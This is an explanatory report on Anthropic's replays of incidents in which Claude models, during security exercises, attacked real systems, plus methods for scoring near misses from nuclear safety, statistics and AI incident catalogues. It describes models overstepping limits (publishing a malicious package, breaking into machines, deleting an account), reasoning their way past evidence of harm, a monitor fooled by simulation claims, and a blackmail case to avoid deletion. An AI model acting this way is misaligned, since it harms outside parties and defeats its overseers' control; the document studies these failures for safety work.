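In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment in which it applied resampling to its own incidents. All occurred during capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. No prompt specified which systems were off limits.

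A search that eventually covered hundreds of millions of transcripts found four incidents, each involving a different model: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company replayed the first three.

The incident with the early Opus 4.6 began when the model accidentally made its practice target unreachable by giving it an internet address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was impossible and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other routes to the target, reached a stranger's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, and read one person's private information. Anthropic provisionally judges this less worrying than the other three incidents, largely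 because the model tried so often to stop.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Mythos 5's task was to break into a made-up company. It found a document indicating that one of the company's users regularly installed a Python package. That package did not exist on PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the user to install it.

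The model had reached the real internet by its 30th action and settled on this plan before its 70th. It then took more than a thousand actions trying to register with PyPI, which required an email address. It looked for phone numbers and cryptocurrency, and tried payment credentials, before it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

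The model described the internet as a simulation throughout its reasoning. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in its reasoning at only three actions, or 1% of the total. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation at 72% of actions and did not address the question at the other 27%.

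The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model could ignore it. The copies also had not read the prompt's false claim that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. Even so, the original model should have given that claim less weight as contrary evidence accumulated, and it never tested the claim systematically.

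As the run went on, the model also became less likely to acknowledge, when asked, that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic tested this by cutting the transcript at many points and inserting a question about it. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of the answers acknowledged the possibility. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when the package went online it was near zero. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the long transcript to save space, which suggests that the accumulated text had been influencing the answers. Acknowledgements also rose from 13% to 27% when the question assured the model that its reply would be a private note.

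Anthropic next edited the evidence the model saw at action 58, when it was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious package. The researchers altered the preceding output or inserted a new one to add signs of a real or a simulated system, such as certificate information, then let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still acted outside the practice environment about 45% of the time, whichever evidence it had seen. At action 58 it did so more often, between about 74% and 89% of the time, and the evidence again made no clear difference.

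A blunter edit did stop the model from ever uploading the package by its original route. The researchers added one line to a tool's output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of continuations, however, the model searched for a simulated way to upload the package.

The blunt notice changed the model's behavior, which suggests that the model was not indifferent to real harm. The subtler signs did not reduce its attacks even when it was writing that the target might be real, which suggests that it was not simply mistaken about where it was. Both results fit a model that carried on unless it was certain of doing harm, a willingness Anthropic calls *recklessness*. The notice may also have acted partly as an instruction, since telling the model that a host is not part of the exercise hints that the host is off limits.

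The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took after the reminder before it chose again.

| Turns since the reminder | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues mainly because it has already been doing so. The experiment may overstate how quickly a reminder loses its effect in practice. If the intervening turns came from the original transcript, as the description suggests, the model was reading a record in which it had apparently ignored the reminder up to three times. In a live run, it would usually have stopped at the first opportunity, so there would be no such record. Still, the results suggest that operators should put a reminder immediately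 before a risky action rather than rely on an earlier one.

### The internal research model that stopped

The internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the public internet, spent a long time testing whether it was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. The model then scanned the addresses near its old target, assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. It downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

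That good ending was largely luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of continuations and continued the attack in most of the others. Someone who read only the original transcript would reasonably have credited the model's judgement.

How much of this was luck depends on how correlated the model's decisions at different moments were, which the replays did not measure. The investigators chose this moment because the model had stopped there, but it could have stopped at many others. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, so that a model that had once reasoned that it should continue would do so again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which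 case is closer to the truth.

In a further edit, the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and the model never backed off. They also tried *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of the model's reasoning for it. The model always backed off when the opening said the environment was real and always continued when it said the environment was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so prefilling itself had some effect, but far less than the change from 0% to 100% between the other two openings. Those two had a much stronger effect than the handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted, perhaps because they settled whether the environment was real, which the model's decision depended on.

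Anthropic also replayed the period in which the model was testing the internet. The model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original mistake was typical. When shown only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, the model never attacked them, but it always looked for simulated targets instead.

The researchers reduced this persistence by changing the instructions to give the model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed. The model had to give a valid reason, and they promised that it would not be penalized. It quit within four turns every time when restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when restarted from the later point where it was deliberating about whether the internet was real. The command thus worked best before the model had begun to look for alternatives.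 The early Opus 4.6 had tried to use such a command and found it broken.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It attacked that company's website, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four runs of the exercise went wrong in this way, and Anthropic examined the most aggressive one in depth.

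Opus 4.7 treated its target as real rather than simulated. Its reasoning referred to real users, and when the researchers interrupted to ask whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

Anthropic tested both beliefs by editing the transcript. In one version, the researchers inserted a domain registration record showing a business several years old, which suggested that the setting was real. In another, they added a banner to the company's system stating that access was not permitted. In a third, they added a note to the user's turn that prohibited access outright.

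| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the operator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages match whole numbers of continuations out of 48. If that was the sample size, the registration record changed the outcome of one continuation, and the test was too small to rule out an effect of about ten points in either direction. The banner caused a fall of about 46 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

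These results suggest that Opus 4.7 needed information about what it was allowed to touch. Its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the replays. Making the environment look more real, the repair that the transcript of Mythos 5 might point to, would have done little for Opus 4.7, because it had already identified the environment as real.

### How Anthropic revised its July reading

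Anthropic had first described three of these incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and their reasoning referred to a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real systems believing these were part of the exercise.

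The July post also compared the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was dealing with a real system and continued. Mythos 5 suspected the same but convinced itself otherwise. The internal research model, the newest, recognised that its system was real and stopped. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

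By August 31 the assessment had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, as well as the security failure. It left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real, and said the company was using resampling and other methods to find out.

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of its July reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they said they believed. The replays had undermined the innocent explanation, because Mythos 5 kept attacking when it had reasoned that the target might be real. They had also undermined the hopeful comparison, because the internal model seldom repeated its decision to stop.

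*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a *mistake* if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. The distinction affects the remedy, because blocking destructive commands may be enough for a confused agent but not for one that will look for a way round the block. In July Anthropic had in effect diagnosed mistakes. Its later findings fall somewhere between the two categories, since a model that avoids finding out whether it is doing harm is neither simply confused nor clearly disobedient.

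Investigations often find a more innocent explanation for alarming behaviour, and the essay collects ten such cases. In one, when people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, it blackmailed them in 86% of runs, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a single instruction that had told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals. An innocent explanation is therefore a reasonable first guess, but researchers cannot confirm it from a transcript alone.

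The replays with a scope reminder and an operator's note support one part of Anthropic's July reading, that the models would probably not have strayed if the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. In August the company advised its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be misconfigured, whereas an agent given a false description may explain away whatever contradicts it.

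### What can go wrong in a replay

A replay keeps everything in the transcript before the cut. When Mythos 5 resumed at action 67, its context contained dozens of actions on the real internet and the reasoning behind them. Anthropic acknowledges that misconduct in a continuation may partly reflect the model continuing its earlier behavior. The 45% rate at that point therefore applies to an agent that has already reached action 67, which a model starting the exercise from the beginning might seldom do.

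An edit late in the transcript also does not undo an earlier influence. In their multiple-choice experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a misleading hint, removed the hint, and had the model continue from various points. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned the hint. Similarly, if a model has spent hundreds of steps assuming that it is in a simulation, new evidence that the system is real has to overcome much more than the original sentence in the prompt.

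In the longer continuations, a Claude model invented the tools' replies. This is a particular problem for incidents that depended on whether the environment was real, because an implausible reply gives the agent good reason to conclude, correctly, that it is in a simulation. Single-turn replays avoid the problem, but they show only what the agent attempts next, not whether it persists.

The graders were also language models, and Anthropic's staff could not check all of their judgements by hand, so the company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. A grader that misses one in five harmful continuations will lower every rate but usually leave their order unchanged. The banner's effect on Opus 4.7 is therefore more certain than the internal model's exact figure of 5.5%. Comparisons can still mislead if an edit influences the grader as well as the agent. This is a realistic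 worry because one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's claims about a simulation, but only about 1% when it could.

Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than resampling, saying that researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because the company had just retracted conclusions based on written reasoning. A model's account of itself may be false or incomplete, while a replay measures behaviour directly but in a situation that the investigators have partly made up. The case against Mythos 5 is strongest where the two conflict, as when the model wrote that its target might be real but attacked it just as often.

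Replaying a transcript also requires the model, which usually only its developer has. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had called for independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight-week investigation of its four incidents. The company has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of the text, but not the rates that came from rerunning the model.

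## Measuring how close a near miss came

After a near miss, operators need to know how likely it was to end in catastrophe. To estimate this, they have to rerun the incident with the failures that occurred and randomly redraw whether each remaining barrier works, because repeating the same random outcomes would only reproduce the near miss.

### The precursor formula

A *precursor* is an event that starts or advances a sequence that could end in catastrophe. One formula connects the two:

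rate of catastrophe = rate of the precursor × probability that every remaining barrier then fails

In the database example, the precursor is the deletion of a live table, which happens in 1 run in 500. The only remaining barrier is the backup, which fails 10% of the time. Multiplying 1/500 by 0.1 gives a permanent loss in 1 run in 5,000.

The second factor measures how close the precursor came to a permanent loss. A deletion has a 10% chance of becoming permanent because the backup can fail. Wrong credentials would have been a milder precursor if the agent had already been checking which database it had reached. The check would miss 5% of these cases, and 10% of the resulting deletions would become permanent, so only 1 case in 200 would end in a permanent loss.

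The formula helps when data is scarce because people can estimate its two factors separately. The operators have never seen a permanent loss, but they can estimate the deletion rate from the one deletion they have seen, using Bayesian methods to express the uncertainty. They can also test the backup as often as they like.

Tests of the backup and the credentials can be misleading if both can fail from the same cause. Suppose the agent and the backup system read database addresses from the same configuration file. If someone swaps the live and test addresses, the agent works on the live database while the backup copies the test one. The agent then deletes a live table that has no recent copy.

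| Share of wrong-credential runs caused by the swapped file | Backup fails after a deletion | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 run in 5,000 |
| Half | 55% | 1 run in 909 |
| All | 100% | 1 run in 500 |

Routine restore drills would hardly reveal the problem. If the swapped file causes half the cases, it is present in about 1 run in 1,000, which raises the backup's overall failure rate from 10% to about 10.1%. The operators' one deletion doesn't rule the problem out either. The backup worked, so the two failures don't always coincide, but it had a 45% chance of working even if the file causes half the cases.

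A second backup wouldn't help much either if it read the same file. If the file were behind half the cases, a second backup would cut permanent losses only from 1 run in 909 to 1 in 990, rather than to the 1 in 50,000 expected if all the failures were independent. Giving the backup its own record of the addresses would reduce losses far more.

Sometimes the last barrier is the agent's own restraint or a person's judgement. Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. In another case in 2026, a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. Investigators can't replay the maintainer's decision to find out how often the maintainer would refuse.

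### How the nuclear industry scores its near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied this reasoning to reactors since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how likely each serious event at a power plant was to lead to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. A review committee had proposed such analyses in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

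When the programme began, federal law already required plants to report failures of safety equipment, and the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant who would notice if a failure went unreported. AI lacks this advantage. The first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

Analysts score an event by placing it on an *event tree*. The tree starts from a disturbance, such as the loss of the water supply that cools the reactor. At each safety system, it splits into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails, and every path ends with the core either safe or damaged. Analysts treat equipment that failed in the real event as failed, and assign the usual failure probability to equipment that worked. The score is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage.

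Suppose a plant loses its main water supply while one of its two auxiliary pumps is broken. If the other pump fails 1 time in 100, and the operators then fail to cool the core another way 1 time in 100, the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented, and real models contain many more branches. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts first calculate the risk without any repairs by the crew, then consider what the crew could realistically have restored. A second analyst reviews the result, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

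Many events involve broken equipment but no disturbance. In those cases the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole period it lasted. For either kind of event, the main thresholds are:

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Classification |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 or more | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor |

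The bottom threshold is higher for disturbances at some plants, to exclude routine shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor.

Analysts also look for other faults that overlapped with the event. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down and every system it needs works properly. Twenty days later, a backup cooling pump that wasn't needed during the shutdown fails a test, and engineers conclude it wouldn't have worked then either. The event was therefore closer to an accident than it had looked. The database operators could do the same by testing all their barriers soon after a near miss, including the ones that weren't needed.

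### Davis-Besse

In February 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found three leaking nozzles in the lid of its reactor vessel. Corrosion had eaten away the structural steel around one of them, leaving only the stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. That nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

The operator found two more faults later that year. After a major leak, a plant of this kind collects the spilled water in a sump and pumps it back through the reactor. At Davis-Besse, loose debris could have blocked the sump's screen, and any debris that got through could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

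The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treated all three faults as present together for a year and estimated that they had raised the probability of core damage by 0.006. One path accounted for 0.0048 of this, the product of three estimated probabilities. The analysts gave the damaged lid a 0.03 probability of causing a large leak during the year, compared with 0.000005 for leaks of that size at a normal plant. Debris would then block the sump with probability 0.2, and the blockage would stop the pumps with probability 0.8.

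With a sound lid, the sump and pump faults would each have scored only a few in a million on the analysts' best estimates. They mattered far more at Davis-Besse because the damaged lid made a leak likely, and a plant needs its sump and pumps during a leak. Scoring each fault separately and adding the results would have missed most of the danger.

The lid never burst, but the analysts did not take this as proof that it was strong enough. They asked experts how the damage might have developed, simulated many possible versions of it, and counted how often the lid would have failed. The total probability ranged from a few thousandths to several hundredths, depending on how reliable they assumed the sump to be. The precise figure of 6 in 1,000 is therefore less certain than the conclusion that this was a significant precursor. As of July 2024, the NRC had recorded no significant precursors since.

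In 1990 the nuclear programme identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports, because the criteria and models changed often. Nobody has event trees with measured failure rates for AI agents, but an operator can still draw a small tree for one system and use even rough figures to see which barrier the system's safety depends on.

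### Whether small failures share causes with large ones

The precursor formula covers near misses that lie on a known path to catastrophe. Many safety managers have relied on the looser idea that reducing minor incidents of every kind will reduce disasters too. This idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none.

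Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, objected that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that the description of the 330 accidents changed between editions of the book. A more basic objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, but preventing slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion.

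Reducing the number of incidents does not always reduce permanent losses. Suppose the migration agent misspells a column name in 1 run in 10, and the database rejects the command. Halving these errors would remove 25 incidents from every 500 runs but prevent no permanent losses, because a rejected command can't delete a table.

A count of near misses that ignores severity is a poor guide to danger, because even genuine precursors can differ greatly in risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72.

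The critics have not ruled out that near misses and disasters can share causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) pointed out that people often confuse Heinrich's fixed ratio with the separate claim that minor and major events have common causes. They compared British railway events of different severity and found broadly similar causes. So the ratio can be wrong for a whole industry even if a particular near miss shows how a catastrophe would happen. For the database operators, the deletion is a good guide to permanent loss because every permanent loss of this kind begins with a deletion.

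### Extrapolating from close calls to collisions

Some dangers have no clear sequence of barriers, but investigators can still measure how close each event came to an accident. At a road junction, they can record the time between one car leaving a spot and another arriving there. A gap of zero is a collision. Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko (2006) used these gaps, rather than crash records, to estimate how often cars would collide at junctions.

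Suppose cameras record 1,000 gaps shorter than two seconds in a year, 100 shorter than one and a half seconds, and 10 shorter than one second. The count falls tenfold each time the limit drops by half a second. If the pattern continues, there will be one gap a year shorter than half a second and one collision every ten years, even though the cameras have not recorded any collisions.

*Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, justifies this sort of extrapolation. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of a small family of curves, whatever the rest of the data look like. Investigators fit such a curve to the closest calls and extend it to the point of collision. The method assumes that the process behind the observed near misses also produces collisions. That assumption could fail at a junction if drivers who deliberately accept a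 one-second gap would brake hard to avoid a shorter one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and see no harmful answers, then release it to people who send billions. Even a query that has produced only safe answers has some probability of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this its *elicitation probability* and use it to measure closeness to a harmful answer, as the gap between cars measures closeness to a crash.

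Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. The researchers found that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above one in a thousand. The exponent has halved, from 6 to 3, while n grew tenfold. If it keeps halving, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 3% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18% of the time.

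The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the test queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

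The forecasts of misaligned actions were more accurate. Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions a developer might give the model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test set had made the model favour the misaligned answer. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

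They also calculated the chance that at least one query in a whole deployment would produce the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 39%.

Operators with one alarming transcript can resample it to estimate a single elicitation probability, but one probability is not enough to fit a curve. They would also need to resample many ordinary episodes to find out whether the alarming one was an extreme case of a common tendency. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users give a model new kinds of work or when attackers adapt to it.

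### Why people read near misses as successes

A good measure of closeness is useful partly because people judge closeness badly. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to evaluate a spacecraft project manager who made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, while the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager about as favorably after a lucky escape as after a success, and more harshly after a failure.

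Near misses also affected what people chose to do. In a simulated Mars mission, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a rover when a dust storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the odds.

Becoming more confident after a near miss is sometimes justified. When the backup restores the table, the operators have slightly more reason to trust the backup. But the participants in the rover experiment already knew the odds, so the earlier escapes gave them no new information. The operators would make a similar mistake if they concluded from the successful restore that deletions are harmless, because even a backup that fails 10% of the time usually works.

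In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people understand the near miss. Their experiments involved hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after an event they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when the description made plain that a disaster had almost happened.

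The wording of an incident report therefore affects how readers judge the event. They may see a success in "The backup restored the table within an hour," while "One deletion in ten would have been permanent" shows how close the same event came to permanent data loss.

No equally direct experiment has tested people who supervise AI agents, but they may be especially prone to this bias because most runs go well. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated satisfactory use can make people rely on an AI system more than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance. The paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how often this happens.

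### What AI incident records capture

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed public catalogue of agent failures, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. In one event, which closely resembles the database example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

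In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and someone suffered real harm in 81 of these (24%). The full set of records shows that this share depends on how events reach the catalogue, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures cause harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
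| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Security researchers publish many weaknesses that nobody has exploited, and each one lowers the overall share. Leaving out the records from one researcher's website raises the share from 24% to 31%.

Of the catalogue's 92 failures without an attacker, which are the most relevant to accidents like the deletion, 87 caused harm. That is about 17 harmful accidents for every harmless one, whereas industries that look for near misses usually find far more near misses than accidents. This is probably because people seldom mention an agent's mistake unless it destroys something they can't restore from a backup, though agents could also have unusually few near misses.

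The catalogue also lacks information an investigator would need to score a near miss. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not state whether any safeguard worked or failed, and no record establishes what level of access the agent's tools had. Without it, nobody can estimate the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using the catalogue to estimate failure rates or to judge how well safeguards work.

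Some laws will lead developers to report a few more near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to evade their monitoring, even if no one has been harmed. But the requirement covers only the largest developers and a narrow kind of event, so it wouldn't apply to a migration agent that deletes a table and has its mistake repaired.

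Operators have to keep these records themselves. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component separately, including the filters that screen an agent's actions, so that investigators can tell which component caught the error. They also recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, along with any errors. For the deletion, the records would include which database the credentials opened, when the backup last ran, what it copied, and whether anyone had to intervene to complete the restore.

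These records are useful only if they are kept long enough. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a set period and extending that period when an investigation begins, or from the outset where an incident would be especially likely or severe. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange to have none kept. A near miss may prompt no complaint, so the log can be gone before anyone realises there was something to investigate.

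## Updating an estimate of risk after one event

To use the precursor formula, the database operators need to estimate the rate of deletions from a single deletion in 500 runs. Bayesian inference, the usual method for such cases, starts from a *prior*, the probabilities someone holds before seeing the data. It combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior*, the probabilities that person should hold afterwards.

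### One deletion in 500 runs

Let p be the chance that a run deletes a live table. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing x deletions in n runs is proportional to

pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Statisticians often describe the prior with a *beta distribution*, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. The height of the curve at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so their exponents add:

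pᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹

The posterior is therefore another beta distribution, with *a* + x in place of *a* and *b* + n − x in place of *b*. The mean of a beta distribution is *a* / (*a* + *b*), which makes the new estimate

estimated rate = (*a* + x) / (*a* + *b* + n)

The prior in effect adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the real record. Operators with no expectations might choose a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, or the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians favour because it gives consistent results however one expresses the rate. Operators with experience of similar agents might choose a prior equivalent to one failure in 10,000 runs.

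| Prior | *a* | *b* | Estimate after 500 clean runs | Estimate after one deletion in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| One failure in 10,000 runs | 1 | 9,999 | 0.0095% | 0.019% |

The deletion doubles or triples each estimate, but the choice of prior changes the estimate much more. The experienced operators' prior gives an estimate about one-sixteenth of the one from the Jeffreys prior, and the 500 runs can't show which is right.

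A confidence interval does not require a prior. For one deletion in 500 runs, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. At the lower end, seeing even one deletion would be surprising, and at the upper end, seeing so few would be.

This range is too wide to settle whether the one-minute check was worth running. At a rate of 1 in 500, it was worth running if the operators would give up about 88 hours of work to avoid a permanent loss. At 1 in 90 the threshold is about 16 hours, and at 1 in 20,000 it is about 3,500. Ten deletions in 5,000 runs would narrow the interval to between 0.1% and 0.37%, but collecting that evidence would require more deletions.

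### Testing a claim about a safeguard

One event can be much more informative when it tests a definite claim. Suppose the operators have a safeguard meant to block deletions of live tables. A deletion gets through once in a million runs if the safeguard works, and once in a hundred if it doesn't. The operators are 99% sure that it works (odds of 99 to 1) when the agent deletes a live table.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. A deletion is 10,000 times as likely if the safeguard is broken, so the odds that it is broken become 10,000 to 99, or about 100 to 1. This one event reverses the operators' confident belief that the safeguard works, although they still know little about the exact rate.

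The 99-to-1 odds that the safeguard works have to be the operators' odds just before the run that failed, after counting the 499 clean runs. Each clean run is only slight evidence that the safeguard works, but together they would move someone from odds of about 3 to 2 that it was broken to 99 to 1 that it worked. If the operators had held 99-to-1 odds before the first run, then after 499 clean runs and one deletion they would put the chance that the safeguard was broken at 40%.

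The calculation also goes wrong if the operators leave out an explanation. Suppose the safeguard works, but a recent software change lets one kind of migration bypass it, again leading to a deletion once in a hundred runs. If the operators had considered this explanation before the deletion, they would have thought it five times as likely as a broken safeguard.

| Explanation | Weight before | Chance of a deletion | Probability after |
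|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard works | 99 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| The safeguard is broken | 1 | 1 in 100 | 17% |
| A software change bypasses it | 5 | 1 in 100 | 83% |

The deletion still shows that something was wrong. But operators who had considered only two explanations would spend their time repairing a safeguard that probably works, and would leave the bypass in place. They can't find a missing explanation by recalculating the probabilities of the ones they already have, which is one reason to collect interpretations from several kinds of specialist. They can then test the explanations with replays, for example by running the same migration with and without the software change.

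Anthropic's July account of its agents' attacks had a similar weakness. It allowed for only an honest mistake or deliberate disobedience, which left out the recklessness that the company later diagnosed.

### Failures that people hear about

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a migration agent 500 times, and each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting a table. About five companies will lose a table. Each of those five will see one failure in 500 runs, which is 200 times the true rate, while the other 995 will see none. The combined record of five failures in 500,000 runs matches the true rate, but outsiders usually hear only from the companies that had a failure.

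A company that has had a failure can correct for this by using the other companies' experience as its prior. If that prior is equivalent to one failure in 100,000 runs, the company's estimate after the deletion is about 1 in 50,000, only twice the true rate. This works as long as the agents and their working conditions are alike. If one company's agent is worse, a prior based on the others' good record will keep its estimate too low for a long time.

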